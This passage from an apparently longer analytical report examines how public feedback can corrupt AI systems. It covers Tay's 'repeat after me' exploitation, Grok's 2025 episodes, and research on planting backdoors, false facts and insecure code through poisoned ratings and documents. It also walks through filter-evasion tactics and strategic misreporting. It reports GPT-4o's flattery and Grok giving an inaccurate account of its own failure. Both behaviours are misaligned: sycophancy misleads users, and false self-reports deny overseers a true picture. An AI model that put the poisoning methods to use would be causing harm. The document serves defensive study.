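Testing whether a bot learned from an attack requires asking it the same neutral questions many times, in fresh conversations, before and after the attack. Nobody has published such a test of Tay. A few shocking replies are weak evidence of learning because Tay was inconsistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism. If a bot had given hostile answers to one question in ten since its launch, reporters could find thousands of them among 96,000 posts even if the attack had changed nothing.

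### Did Tay learn bad values?

Most of Tay's worst posts probably repeated what users had dictated to it. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer said he had analysed tens of thousands of posts and found that dictation was almost always the cause. He published only a small sample, which he admitted was not random, so readers cannot check the proportion. The Verge claimed only that "many" of the nastiest posts were copies.

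Thomas at first believed that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and that Tay reused them with other people. He withdrew this claim the same day because he searched for later uses and found none. He also noticed that the press was relying on pictures posted by the trolls, which did not always show what came before Tay's words. Trolls who wanted credit for corrupting an AI had a reason to leave out the command.

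Tay also gave some offensive replies that no user had dictated. In the most famous case, a user in a dull conversation asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas checked the thread and agreed that Tay was not echoing the user. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) cites the reply as a sign that Tay had "internalized" what the trolls taught it. But the public data used to build the bot would already have mentioned Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism together, and Thomas read the sentence as the ordinary garbling of a program that draws on a large body of text. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports a similar exchange on launch day, in which Tay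 answered the journalist's mild tease about pop singers with a crude remark about rape. Either reply could have come from the original data as easily as from that day's users.

The timing also counts against rapid learning. If hostile messages had been changing Tay, six hours of them should have made it steadily worse. But according to Thomas, the trouble came when people found the command. This evidence isn't decisive, because Microsoft could have been updating Tay in batches, and forum threads include only what trolls thought worth sharing.

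The main reason to think that Tay learned from its attackers is that Microsoft intended it to improve through conversation. But the company's public statements did not say that Tay would rewrite its own behaviour within hours. The website linked Tay getting smarter to a more personalised experience, which could mean remembering things about each user separately. Lee wrote that Microsoft expected "to learn more" from increased interaction and the AI "to get better and better", which would also fit a plan for engineers to study the conversations and retrain Tay months later.

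The claim has some expert support. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists Tay as a case of attackers corrupting a system's data. According to the version on PromptRiskDB, users skewed Tay's dataset through the repeat function, and Tay then produced hateful language unprompted to innocent users. The entry may rest on inside knowledge, since Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the threat matrix that ATLAS grew out of. But the entry's account depends on dictated phrases turning up later in other conversations, and Thomas looked for such cases and found none. Tay may have learned from its attackers, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

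The opposite claim, that Tay was only a set of old rules, is no better supported. Thomas argued in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that the repeat function came from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. He found a rule for "repeat after me" in a copy of ALICE's files, but that rule's scripted reply was to stop playing word games. The live version he tried answered the command with three dots and echoed only text that followed "repeat this". The resemblance makes a leftover rule plausible but doesn't show where Microsoft got it. Thomas acknowledged he had no access to Tay's code.

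Even a visible change in Tay's opinions could have come from its makers. Asked early on about Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the video game industry, Tay seemed to support it. Later it sent several people almost identical replies condemning the campaign. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) suggested that staff had stepped in, while Thomas thought the replies came from a built-in rule. On either explanation the change came from Microsoft, but someone who compared Tay's answers over the day might have concluded that Twitter users had taught it to condemn Gamergate.

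A hobbyist's story, which Thomas quotes from an online forum, is a clearer example of learning. The hobbyist's chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asians to a single vitriolic user. Months later the bot had mostly picked up other material but still occasionally said something racist. The story is unverified, but it includes two kinds of evidence that nobody has published for Tay: a record linking the behaviour to particular messages, and behaviour that lasted well after them.

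### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X (formerly Twitter). Three episodes in 2025 each involved a different kind of influence and a different role for users.

In May, Grok began posting unsupported claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed them entirely to a fault on the operator's side, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places in front of every conversation. In the notation above, it is a part of x that every user shares. Whoever edits it can alter every reply at once without any training, whereas a Twitter user using the repeat command had to dictate Tay's posts one at a time.

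In June, Musk asked X users to reply to him with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. This was a crude participatory value process, and the only one of the three episodes aimed at learning in the strict sense. Anyone who saw the post and cared to answer could take part, which favoured people who already shared Musk's view of what other chatbots were suppressing, without anyone needing to organise them. Even sincere and accurate replies could have given a model a lopsided picture, because Musk had asked only for divisive facts. How much this mattered depends on which replies xAI used and how it checked them, which Musk's post did not specify.

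Grok's July episode looks most like Tay's. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's X account that evening, though Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that people could still chat with Grok privately. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which put much of the blame on users.

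xAI's fuller statement, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, put more of it on the company. An update to code "upstream" of the bot had been active for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay. Outdated code in the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company said that the underlying language model was not involved. It also identified instructions that had come with the update. According to Israel National News, these told Grok to reply "just like a human" and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The result, xAI said in a passage that ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* quotes, was "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user".

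If this is right, Grok's behavior in July was caused by its context. Grok read hateful posts, followed instructions to answer in kind, and stopped when xAI removed the code, with no change to the model. Users and xAI both contributed, but xAI's part seems to have been decisive, since X had plenty of extremist posts before the update and they had not had this effect on Grok. Many of the people who wrote those posts were presumably writing for each other, not trying to manipulate Grok. The users who deliberately coaxed it into praising Hitler were manipulating it, though they were exploiting a weakness that xAI had just introduced.

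xAI's account warrants caution because outsiders could not inspect the code and the company had a commercial interest in clearing the model. It unveiled a new version, Grok 4, the day after the posts. According to KnowTechie, the antisemitic posts began soon after 4 July, when Musk announced that Grok had "significantly improved". The update ran for 16 hours, so it could not explain any posts made days before it. xAI also attributed the instructions to an "unintended action", but it described the code as outdated. The accident may therefore have been restoring old instructions that someone had once written on purpose.

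Grok's own explanation was even less reliable. According to PolitiFact, at about 6 p.m. Eastern time that day, Grok described its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI later said that the model was not the cause. A chatbot writes such an explanation from text that may not include any record of what went wrong.

### From a chatbot to a consultation

Tay was unusually easy to attack. Anyone could use it for free, and one person could send as many messages as he liked. Microsoft had no reliable check on messages before Tay repeated them under the company's name. Whatever Tay learned from its users, it also had no way for other users to outvote an attacker, so a hundred friendly conversations did not cancel one dictated slur. The attackers do not seem to have hidden. They shared the command on a public board, where Microsoft's staff could have read it hours before Tay went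 offline.

Anthropic's 2023 consultation differed on nearly all these points. It recruited its participants, used moderators and applied a two-group consensus rule, so typing one of Tay's dictated posts into it would have achieved nothing. Tay's failure is therefore poor evidence that consulting the public about an AI system's values must end badly. Tay's worst posts came largely from people looking for a way to embarrass Microsoft, who were not representative of Twitter's users or the public, although New America notes that some commentators saw Tay as a mirror of society.

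Tay is also a poor guide to systems that collect users' input and train on it later. Its attackers could try something, see the result within seconds and tell others what worked. A person who gives false ratings to a model in training may wait months for the next version and never find out whether the ratings made any difference. That delay makes weaknesses harder to find by trial and error, but it also removes the defender's early warning. Microsoft knew within hours that something was wrong because the trolls wanted everyone to see it. An interest group that wanted a model to describe its industry slightly more favorably would try to avoid notice, and Tay's case can't be used to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

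Some obvious fixes would defeat the purpose of asking the public. MIT Technology Review reported a suggestion that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust", or given a stock answer. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, went further. According to IEEE Spectrum, it shut down conversations about politics and religion, and left if the user persisted. (Meta's later BlenderBot 3 tried to filter out hostile users instead.) Zo's rule would have blocked many of Tay's attackers, and it did little harm in a bot meant for small talk. A consultation on an AI system's values could not adopt it, because politics and religion are among the subjects the organisers most need to hear about.

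## Poisoning the feedback that trains a model

Feedback poisoning means giving deliberately misleading ratings or examples in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. Unlike the people who dictated Tay's posts, someone who poisons feedback is trying to change a later version of the model. Researchers have used a few hundred hostile ratings to make small models state false facts and write insecure code. Nobody seems to have published an experiment yet in which hostile users' ratings changed a model's values.

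### When averaging protects a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers have regarded user feedback as fairly safe. Users can rate only what the model wrote, so they cannot put their own words into the training data. Preference tuning is supposed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge. And the honest majority should dilute the influence of a few hostile users.

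Honest ratings dilute hostile ones when everyone rates the same thing. If 10,000 honest users compare the same two answers and 10 per cent of them prefer the slanted one, a hundred hostile users who all choose it raise its support only to about 11 per cent. In the Bradley–Terry model, the slanted answer's score is 2.2 points below the other answer's before the attack and 2.1 points below it afterwards.

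But chatbot users ask about different things. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 honest ratings concern the attacker's subject, and two of those 20 favour the slanted answer. The attacker's hundred ratings raise that to 102 out of 120, or 85 per cent. The other 9,980 honest ratings, on subjects such as recipes and homework, do little to offset the attacker's.

Ordinary ratings on other subjects may affect the attack, because training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. Each rating pushes the model's parameters slightly, and the attacker cares how far they move in the direction he wants. Suppose each of 100 hostile ratings pushes one unit in that direction, and each of 10,000 ordinary ratings pushes a tenth of a unit, for or against him at random. The hostile ratings add up to 100 units. Random pushes mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of their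 number, so the ordinary ratings come to about 10 units one way or the other. Hillel and colleagues explain their own results this way, describing ordinary feedback as "largely orthogonal" (at right angles) to the attack, but they offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure the pushes.

### Counting examples instead of percentages

Other experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever it was given the trigger. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest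 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 harmless ones or 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

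A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. It is probably easier to plant than a change of values, because honest data never contains the trigger and so never teaches the model the right response to it. If someone tries to make a model less favourable to trade unions, feedback from honest users who ask about unions can counteract the attempt. The attackers in these experiments also wrote the poisoned text themselves, which a user who can only rate responses cannot do. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a product.

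The constant number also depends on the developer training on everything it collects. If the developer gathers ten times as many ratings but still trains on a random sample of the same size, about a tenth as many hostile ratings reach the model. Dilution then works as people expected, but the developer also discards most of the honest ratings.

### What a user with a thumbs-up button can do

*LLM Hypnosis*, a paper from MIT, describes an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can only write prompts and rate the replies. To get a statement into the data, the attacker writes prompts that make the model produce it some of the time, then gives it a thumbs-up when it appears and gives the truthful alternative a thumbs-down. The model's uncertainty matters because there would be nothing to reward if it never produced the statement, and a reward would have little left to change if it always did.

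The researchers combined 200 hostile examples with 1,800 from a public set of ordinary feedback, and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their main training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does without the separate preference model and gives a response y to a prompt x the score

r(x, y) = ln( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

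P_old is the probability of the model giving the response before training, and P_new is the probability now. A response that has become twice as likely scores 0.69. Training raises the scores of responses with a thumbs-up and lowers the others.

The results varied widely with the target and the test. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between a true or safe option and the attacker's option, while in the open-ended test it answered a question.

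| Target | Training data | Attacker's option chosen | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 hostile of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 200 hostile of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 100 hostile, 10,000 ordinary | 73% (34% before) | – |
| Insecure code | 200 hostile of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False facts, larger attack | 5,000 hostile of 10,000 | – | 16% |
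| Invented animal, other training method | 200 hostile of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

This version of the attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false option from 5 to 51 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing between two options. It destroyed the model's confidence in the right answer without giving it much confidence in the wrong one. Including the real question in the hostile prompts raised the figure to 65 per cent. The financial news result is stronger and persisted after a hundredfold dilution, though the untouched model already chose the false headline a third of the time.

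In open-ended answers, which are closer to what users see, the model mostly reverted to its earlier answers instead of repeating the false facts, even when 40 per cent of the examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. No developer with a large user base would plausibly face feedback that was half hostile. The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its solutions after training with only 200 hostile examples.

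The last row of the table comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the same score but learns from pairs of responses instead of single ratings. Hillel and colleagues call its effects comparable to the main results. That seems generous, since 11 per cent is far below 51. They also don't make clear whether 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase.

For comparison, the researchers also planted the false examples directly in the training data, as an insider could. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can evidently change what a model treats as fact, so the second of the three reassurances was wrong. The first has held up better, because an attacker who could only prompt and rate did much worse than one who could write the examples.

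The researchers demonstrated the attack only on open models and could not examine whatever safeguards commercial developers use. They found that GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, produced the planted statement in 43 per cent of trials when their prompts invited it to. Such a model can therefore produce the responses an attack needs, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the results. The prompts are also conspicuous, because ordinary users seldom supply the answer they are asking for. A developer could discard ratings from such conversations, and the main experiments do not show how well the attack would then work.

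### From facts to values

Earlier studies of attacks on preference data came somewhat closer to values, but they assumed a more powerful attacker. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who used poisoned preferences to install a trigger that switched off a model's safety training, and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant. PoisonBench, a test from 2024, included attempts to make models mention a particular brand or political figure. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), small increases in the poisoned share produced disproportionately large changes. But a model that mentions a politician more often does not necessarily favour his policies. Hillel and colleagues also point out that attackers in studies of this kind usually control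 both the prompt and the response. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of planted comparisons an attacker needs under DPO.

The closest work on political slant does not involve hostile raters. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers a model whose better answers also carry a bias, such as propaganda or promotion of a brand. Raters choose those answers for their quality, but the comparisons record only which answer won. The preference model can therefore learn to reward the bias along with the quality, and the final stage of training then strengthens both, even if no rater wanted the bias. To exploit this, an outsider would first need to get the slant into the model's good answers.

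It is unclear whether hostile ratings could shift values more easily than facts, because there are arguments on both sides. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to plant than an invented animal because the model could already write such code, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Values resemble the code in that respect, since a model can already be blunt or cautious, and can already describe a strike from the employer's side or the union's.

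On the other hand, honest ratings are much more likely to concern values than an invented animal. Many users reward or punish a model for being too cautious, and an attacker who wanted to make it less cautious in general would have to outweigh their ratings. He would have far fewer ratings to outweigh if he only wanted it to speak well of one company or one obscure regulation. Narrow slants are probably the more realistic target, and they are harder for the developer's testers to notice.

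### Judging raters by their other ratings

Meta faced hostile feedback in 2022, when it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain that Meta would train on the conversations in large batches rather than live, which left time to filter them. Paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of the users' messages in a sample to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate.

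*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents filters for this problem, based on the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. A doubtful rating therefore deserves less trust if the same person's other ratings are doubtful too. The paper also introduces SafetyMix, a test of the filters in which users label messages as safe or unsafe.

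1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts, and for each part train a model on all the others.
2. Have that model predict the labels in the part it has not seen.
3. Score each label by f, the probability that the model gave to the label the user chose.
4. Calculate g, the average of f over the same user's other labels.
5. Combine the two as α × f + (1 − α) × g, and remove the label if the result is below a threshold.

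The weight α sets how much the combined score depends on the label's own probability rather than the user's record. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. A user calls a message safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. If the probabilities of her other labels average 0.9, the combined score is 0.65 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the label is removed.

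In the main test, half the users were hostile and mislabelled 80 per cent of their messages. A classifier trained on everything was wrong 31 per cent of the time. Removing doubtful labels one at a time, regardless of who gave them, reduced this to 19 per cent, and the combined score reduced it to 15. The best method first removed everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed doubtful labels from the remaining users. It reduced the error to 12 per cent, compared with the 8 per cent that removing all the hostile data would have achieved. The test was small, with 200 messages per run and about ten from each user, and the researchers simulated the hostile users by altering the labels on real messages.

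None of the filters reduced the error when users submitted only subtle abuse, without swear words, and marked all of it safe. The error was 21 per cent with no filter and 28 per cent with the method that had worked best. That method still found 63 per cent of the hostile examples, so detecting most of an attack was not enough. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled subtle abuse. If so, a developer would need some trusted examples of whatever the attackers are sending, and it may not know what that is.

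In real BlenderBot conversations, considering the user's other messages also helped to identify bad messages, and Meta planned to filter its training data this way. But those users had not labelled anything, so the test measured how well the method finds poor messages and is only weak evidence about false ratings.

A patient attacker could also build up a good record. In the example above, suppose he gives 90 honest labels that score 0.9 each and 10 false ones that score 0.2. For each false label, his other 99 labels average about 0.84, so the combined score is 0.52 and the filter keeps the label. This attack takes more work, because 200 hostile ratings would need 1,800 honest ones. He could also get around the filter by spreading the hostile ratings over many accounts.

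### Limits that hold against any strategy

A filter that works against simulated trolls may fail once real trolls learn how it operates. Later work has instead tried to prove limits on the damage. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model as it learns and adapts each poisoned example to the model's current state. They calculate an upper bound, which they call a certificate, on the average long-run harm any such strategy can do.

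Their simplest case is a system that keeps a running estimate m of an average. When a new value z arrives, it updates the estimate to

(1 − η) × m + η × z

where η, the learning rate, sets how fast it moves. Suppose the honest values average zero, and a fraction ε of all values comes from an attacker who always sends R. In the long run the estimate then settles around ε × R. If 5 per cent of the values are hostile and the system accepts nothing above 10, this attacker shifts the estimate by 0.5. The certificate also covers cleverer attackers, who choose each value after seeing the current estimate. Dilution works here because every honest value pulls the same number back towards the truth, unlike honest ratings of recipes in the earlier example.

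The developer can use the certificate to choose settings, such as the learning rate or the amount of random noise to add. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the ordinary error plus a multiple of the worst-case harm. A cautious developer can raise that multiple, giving up some accuracy for more protection. They tested the method on simple image-recognition tasks with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned, and the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified worst case. They also tested it on a small preference model that rated answers for helpfulness.

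That preference model was linear, meaning it multiplied fixed measurements of the text by learned weights and added the results. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks, the kind behind current chatbots, to future work. Their image tests also involved an attacker who wanted the model to do badly in general. An interest group might instead want a large error on one narrow subject, which a low limit on average error would still allow.

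Some training uses no ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the model's answers, for example by checking a sum, there are no outside preferences for an attacker to poison. This works for mathematics and much programming. It helps little with values, because somebody must decide how blunt an answer ought to be before a rule can check its bluntness.

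### GPT-4o and the sincere thumbs-up

Honest ratings can also distort a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

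The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. OpenAI believed afterward that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some of the company's expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

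OpenAI has not suggested that anyone attacked the system. As far as is known, the users were real people giving honest reactions, so filtering out hostile users would have removed nobody. A trust score could even have made things worse, because if most users enjoyed the flattery, anyone who marked it down would have looked less reliable for disagreeing with the majority. The fault was that a thumbs-up measured whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, while OpenAI wanted to know whether it had served them well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

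It is uncertain how much the ratings were to blame, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. But the episode confirms that thumbs-up ratings from the public have been used to train a leading commercial model, so the route that *LLM Hypnosis* exploits exists outside the laboratory. OpenAI has since promised to let its testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good. That should help against any distortion testers can notice in conversation, whether or not an attacker caused it, but they would be less likely to notice a slant on a subject they never raised.

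### What filtering throws away

Even in SafetyMix, where each message had a correct label, only 54 per cent of what the best filtering method removed in the main test was troll data. When there were no trolls, the method raised the error from 4 per cent to 5. Those losses are small if the task is to recognise abuse. When people rate values, there may be no correct label to show which of the removed ratings were mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data can contain real, unresolved disagreement about values.

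Suppose 15 per cent of users think a certain kind of joke about religion is harmful. A model trained on everyone's ratings learns to give "harmless" a probability of about 0.85, so a sincere objector's rating scores 0.15, as low as a troll's. If she mostly rates answers about religion, her overall record will be poor, and a filter that removes whole users will also discard her ratings on every other subject. The next model is then trained on fewer objections and gives "harmless" an even higher probability, so the remaining objectors score lower still. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of training, and say it is unknown whether errors would build up or correct themselves.

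Filters could instead test whether each person's ratings are consistent with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express real opinions, because people often answer questions they have no settled view on. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings therefore leaned in particular directions rather than being random noise.

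Removing those ratings gave a truer picture of what people value if the raters were careless, but if they were torn, it excluded their views. Either way, whoever sets the threshold for inconsistency is deciding whose values count, though they may see it as routine data cleaning. The filter would also do little against poisoning, since an attacker with a fixed goal is likely to be among the most consistent raters.

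A developer can reduce the harm to minorities by recording whose ratings a filter removes, and by training once with the filter and once without it to see which answers change. It can also limit how many ratings from each account go into training. This limit applies equally to sincere objectors and trolls because it doesn't depend on their opinions. With a limit of five ratings per account, the 200 hostile ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would have to come from at least 40 accounts, so the limit helps only if one person can't easily open that many.

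## Strategic answers and brigading by real participants

Limiting each person to one account does not make their answers honest. Suppose five people rate how cautious an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer adopts the average. Their honest ratings are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the last person reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.8, close to the 6 she wanted. She used one account under her own name, and the developer cannot detect the lie from the five ratings, because somebody might sincerely want a 10.

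If the developer instead adopts the median, the middle rating when all five are in order, her lie achieves nothing, because the middle of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 is still 5. She could move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would lower it. Nobody else can gain by lying either if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite level and likes the result less the further it moves from that level.

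The average is less distorted if everyone exaggerates. If the two people who want 4 report 0 and the two who want 6 report 10, the average returns to 5. But the developer is left with a record of strong disagreement among people whose real views were at most two points apart. People who answer honestly lose out when others exaggerate.

### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The median works here because the question has a single scale. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that meet three conditions:

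- Voters rank the options, and may hold any ranking at all.
- The rule picks one winner and leaves nothing to chance.
- At least three of the options can win.

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a better result by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Any rule that gives more than one person a say will therefore sometimes reward misreporting.

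The Borda count is a simple example. With three options, each voter's favourite gets two points, the second choice gets one point and the last gets none. Suppose two people rank A first, B second and C last, and two others rank B first, A second and C last. A and B tie on six points. If one of A's supporters falsely ranks C second and B last, B loses a point and A wins.

This matters for AI because the Bradley–Terry model used in preference tuning in effect ranks responses by their Borda count, as Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that raters who understand the rule can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. It suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. By the theorem, these rules can reduce the problem but not remove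 it.

The theorem does not show that lying is common, easy or very harmful. A would-be liar usually has to guess how others will vote, and in a large consultation one ballot seldom changes the result. The theorem applies only if all its conditions hold. For example, when a majority decides between two options, an honest vote is always at least as good as a false one. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as drawing one ballot at random and adopting that person's favourite. Replacing rankings with scores doesn't help, because Gibbard proved a broader result that covers other kinds of ballot.

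Voting "agree" or "disagree" on one statement often affects the chances of other statements too. In Anthropic's 2023 consultation, statements competed for places because there was a limit of 95 ideas. A participant whose favourite was just below the cut-off could have helped it by voting against statements she mildly liked.

### Strategyproof preference tuning

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that several existing methods of preference tuning reward lying. In one example, two raters judge two responses. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. A system that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses A, which gives a total of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But if the first rater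 pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their opinions about warmth cancel out and the system chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make one of these methods perform almost arbitrarily badly, no matter how many other raters there are. She does this by overstating her opinion about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

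Making the system strategyproof can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or 1 per cent with a hundred raters. This is because the method must either follow one fixed rater's preferences, even if all the others disagree, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be bad.

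They then propose a method that nearly removes the incentive to lie, under stronger assumptions:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much she values each feature of a response.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. The total satisfaction lost, compared with the best possible system, is at most of the order of

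√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Recruiting more raters reduces the left-hand term but increases the right-hand one. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the right-hand term from growing. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each, far too few for this kind of guarantee to mean much with a thousand people.

The method also assumes that a model can combine the features in any way, such as being as brief and as thorough as possible at once. Many disputes about values arise because such features conflict. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how the method would perform on a real model.

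Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used real preferences to measure what is lost by ensuring honest answers. They studied random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random for each question and answers as that person would wish. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when she is picked, and then she wants it to be accurate. A single model can do this without a lottery by giving each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 60 per cent prefer the blunt answer, the model gives it 60 per cent of the time.

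Random dictatorship sometimes uses the minority's choice even when the majority's would satisfy people more. If the 60 per cent and the 40 per cent care equally strongly, random dictatorship improves total satisfaction over a coin toss by only a fifth as much as always giving the blunt answer. The losses are smaller when people agree more. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost 16 per cent of the best achievable gain in choices about who should receive a kidney, 26 per cent in choices between chatbot responses, 31 per cent in the distribution of donated food, and 42 per cent in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The chatbot figure comes from 2,387 raters and is probably the best available guide to how much satisfaction is lost by making preference tuning strategyproof. In theory, the loss could be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely about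 something that most people mildly oppose.

They also show that ordinary preference tuning is strategyproof in the special case where raters never waver between two answers, the training prompts match the questions users later ask, and the model answers in proportion to the ratings. In the kidney data, people reversed themselves on 6.9 per cent of repeated questions, so real raters come fairly close to meeting the first condition. The third is harder to meet because developers usually train a model to favour the highest-scoring response, which the result does not cover.

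Another approach gives more weight to people who have been right before. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider drivers who report congestion to a navigation service, which later checks the reports against road sensors and adjusts each driver's weight. They prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly. They also prove that the system's total shortfall, compared with always trusting the most accurate driver, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Under a median rule, which ignores drivers' past accuracy, the average may never fall. The method suits questions of fact much better than questions of value, because no later measurement can show, for example, how blunt a chatbot should have been.

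*The Alignment Game* (2025) reaches a more encouraging result in a model where two parties repeatedly select training material. Neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other does. A public consultation has many more than two parties, and the result covers only what they report, not who takes part.

### Strategic votes on an AI leaderboard

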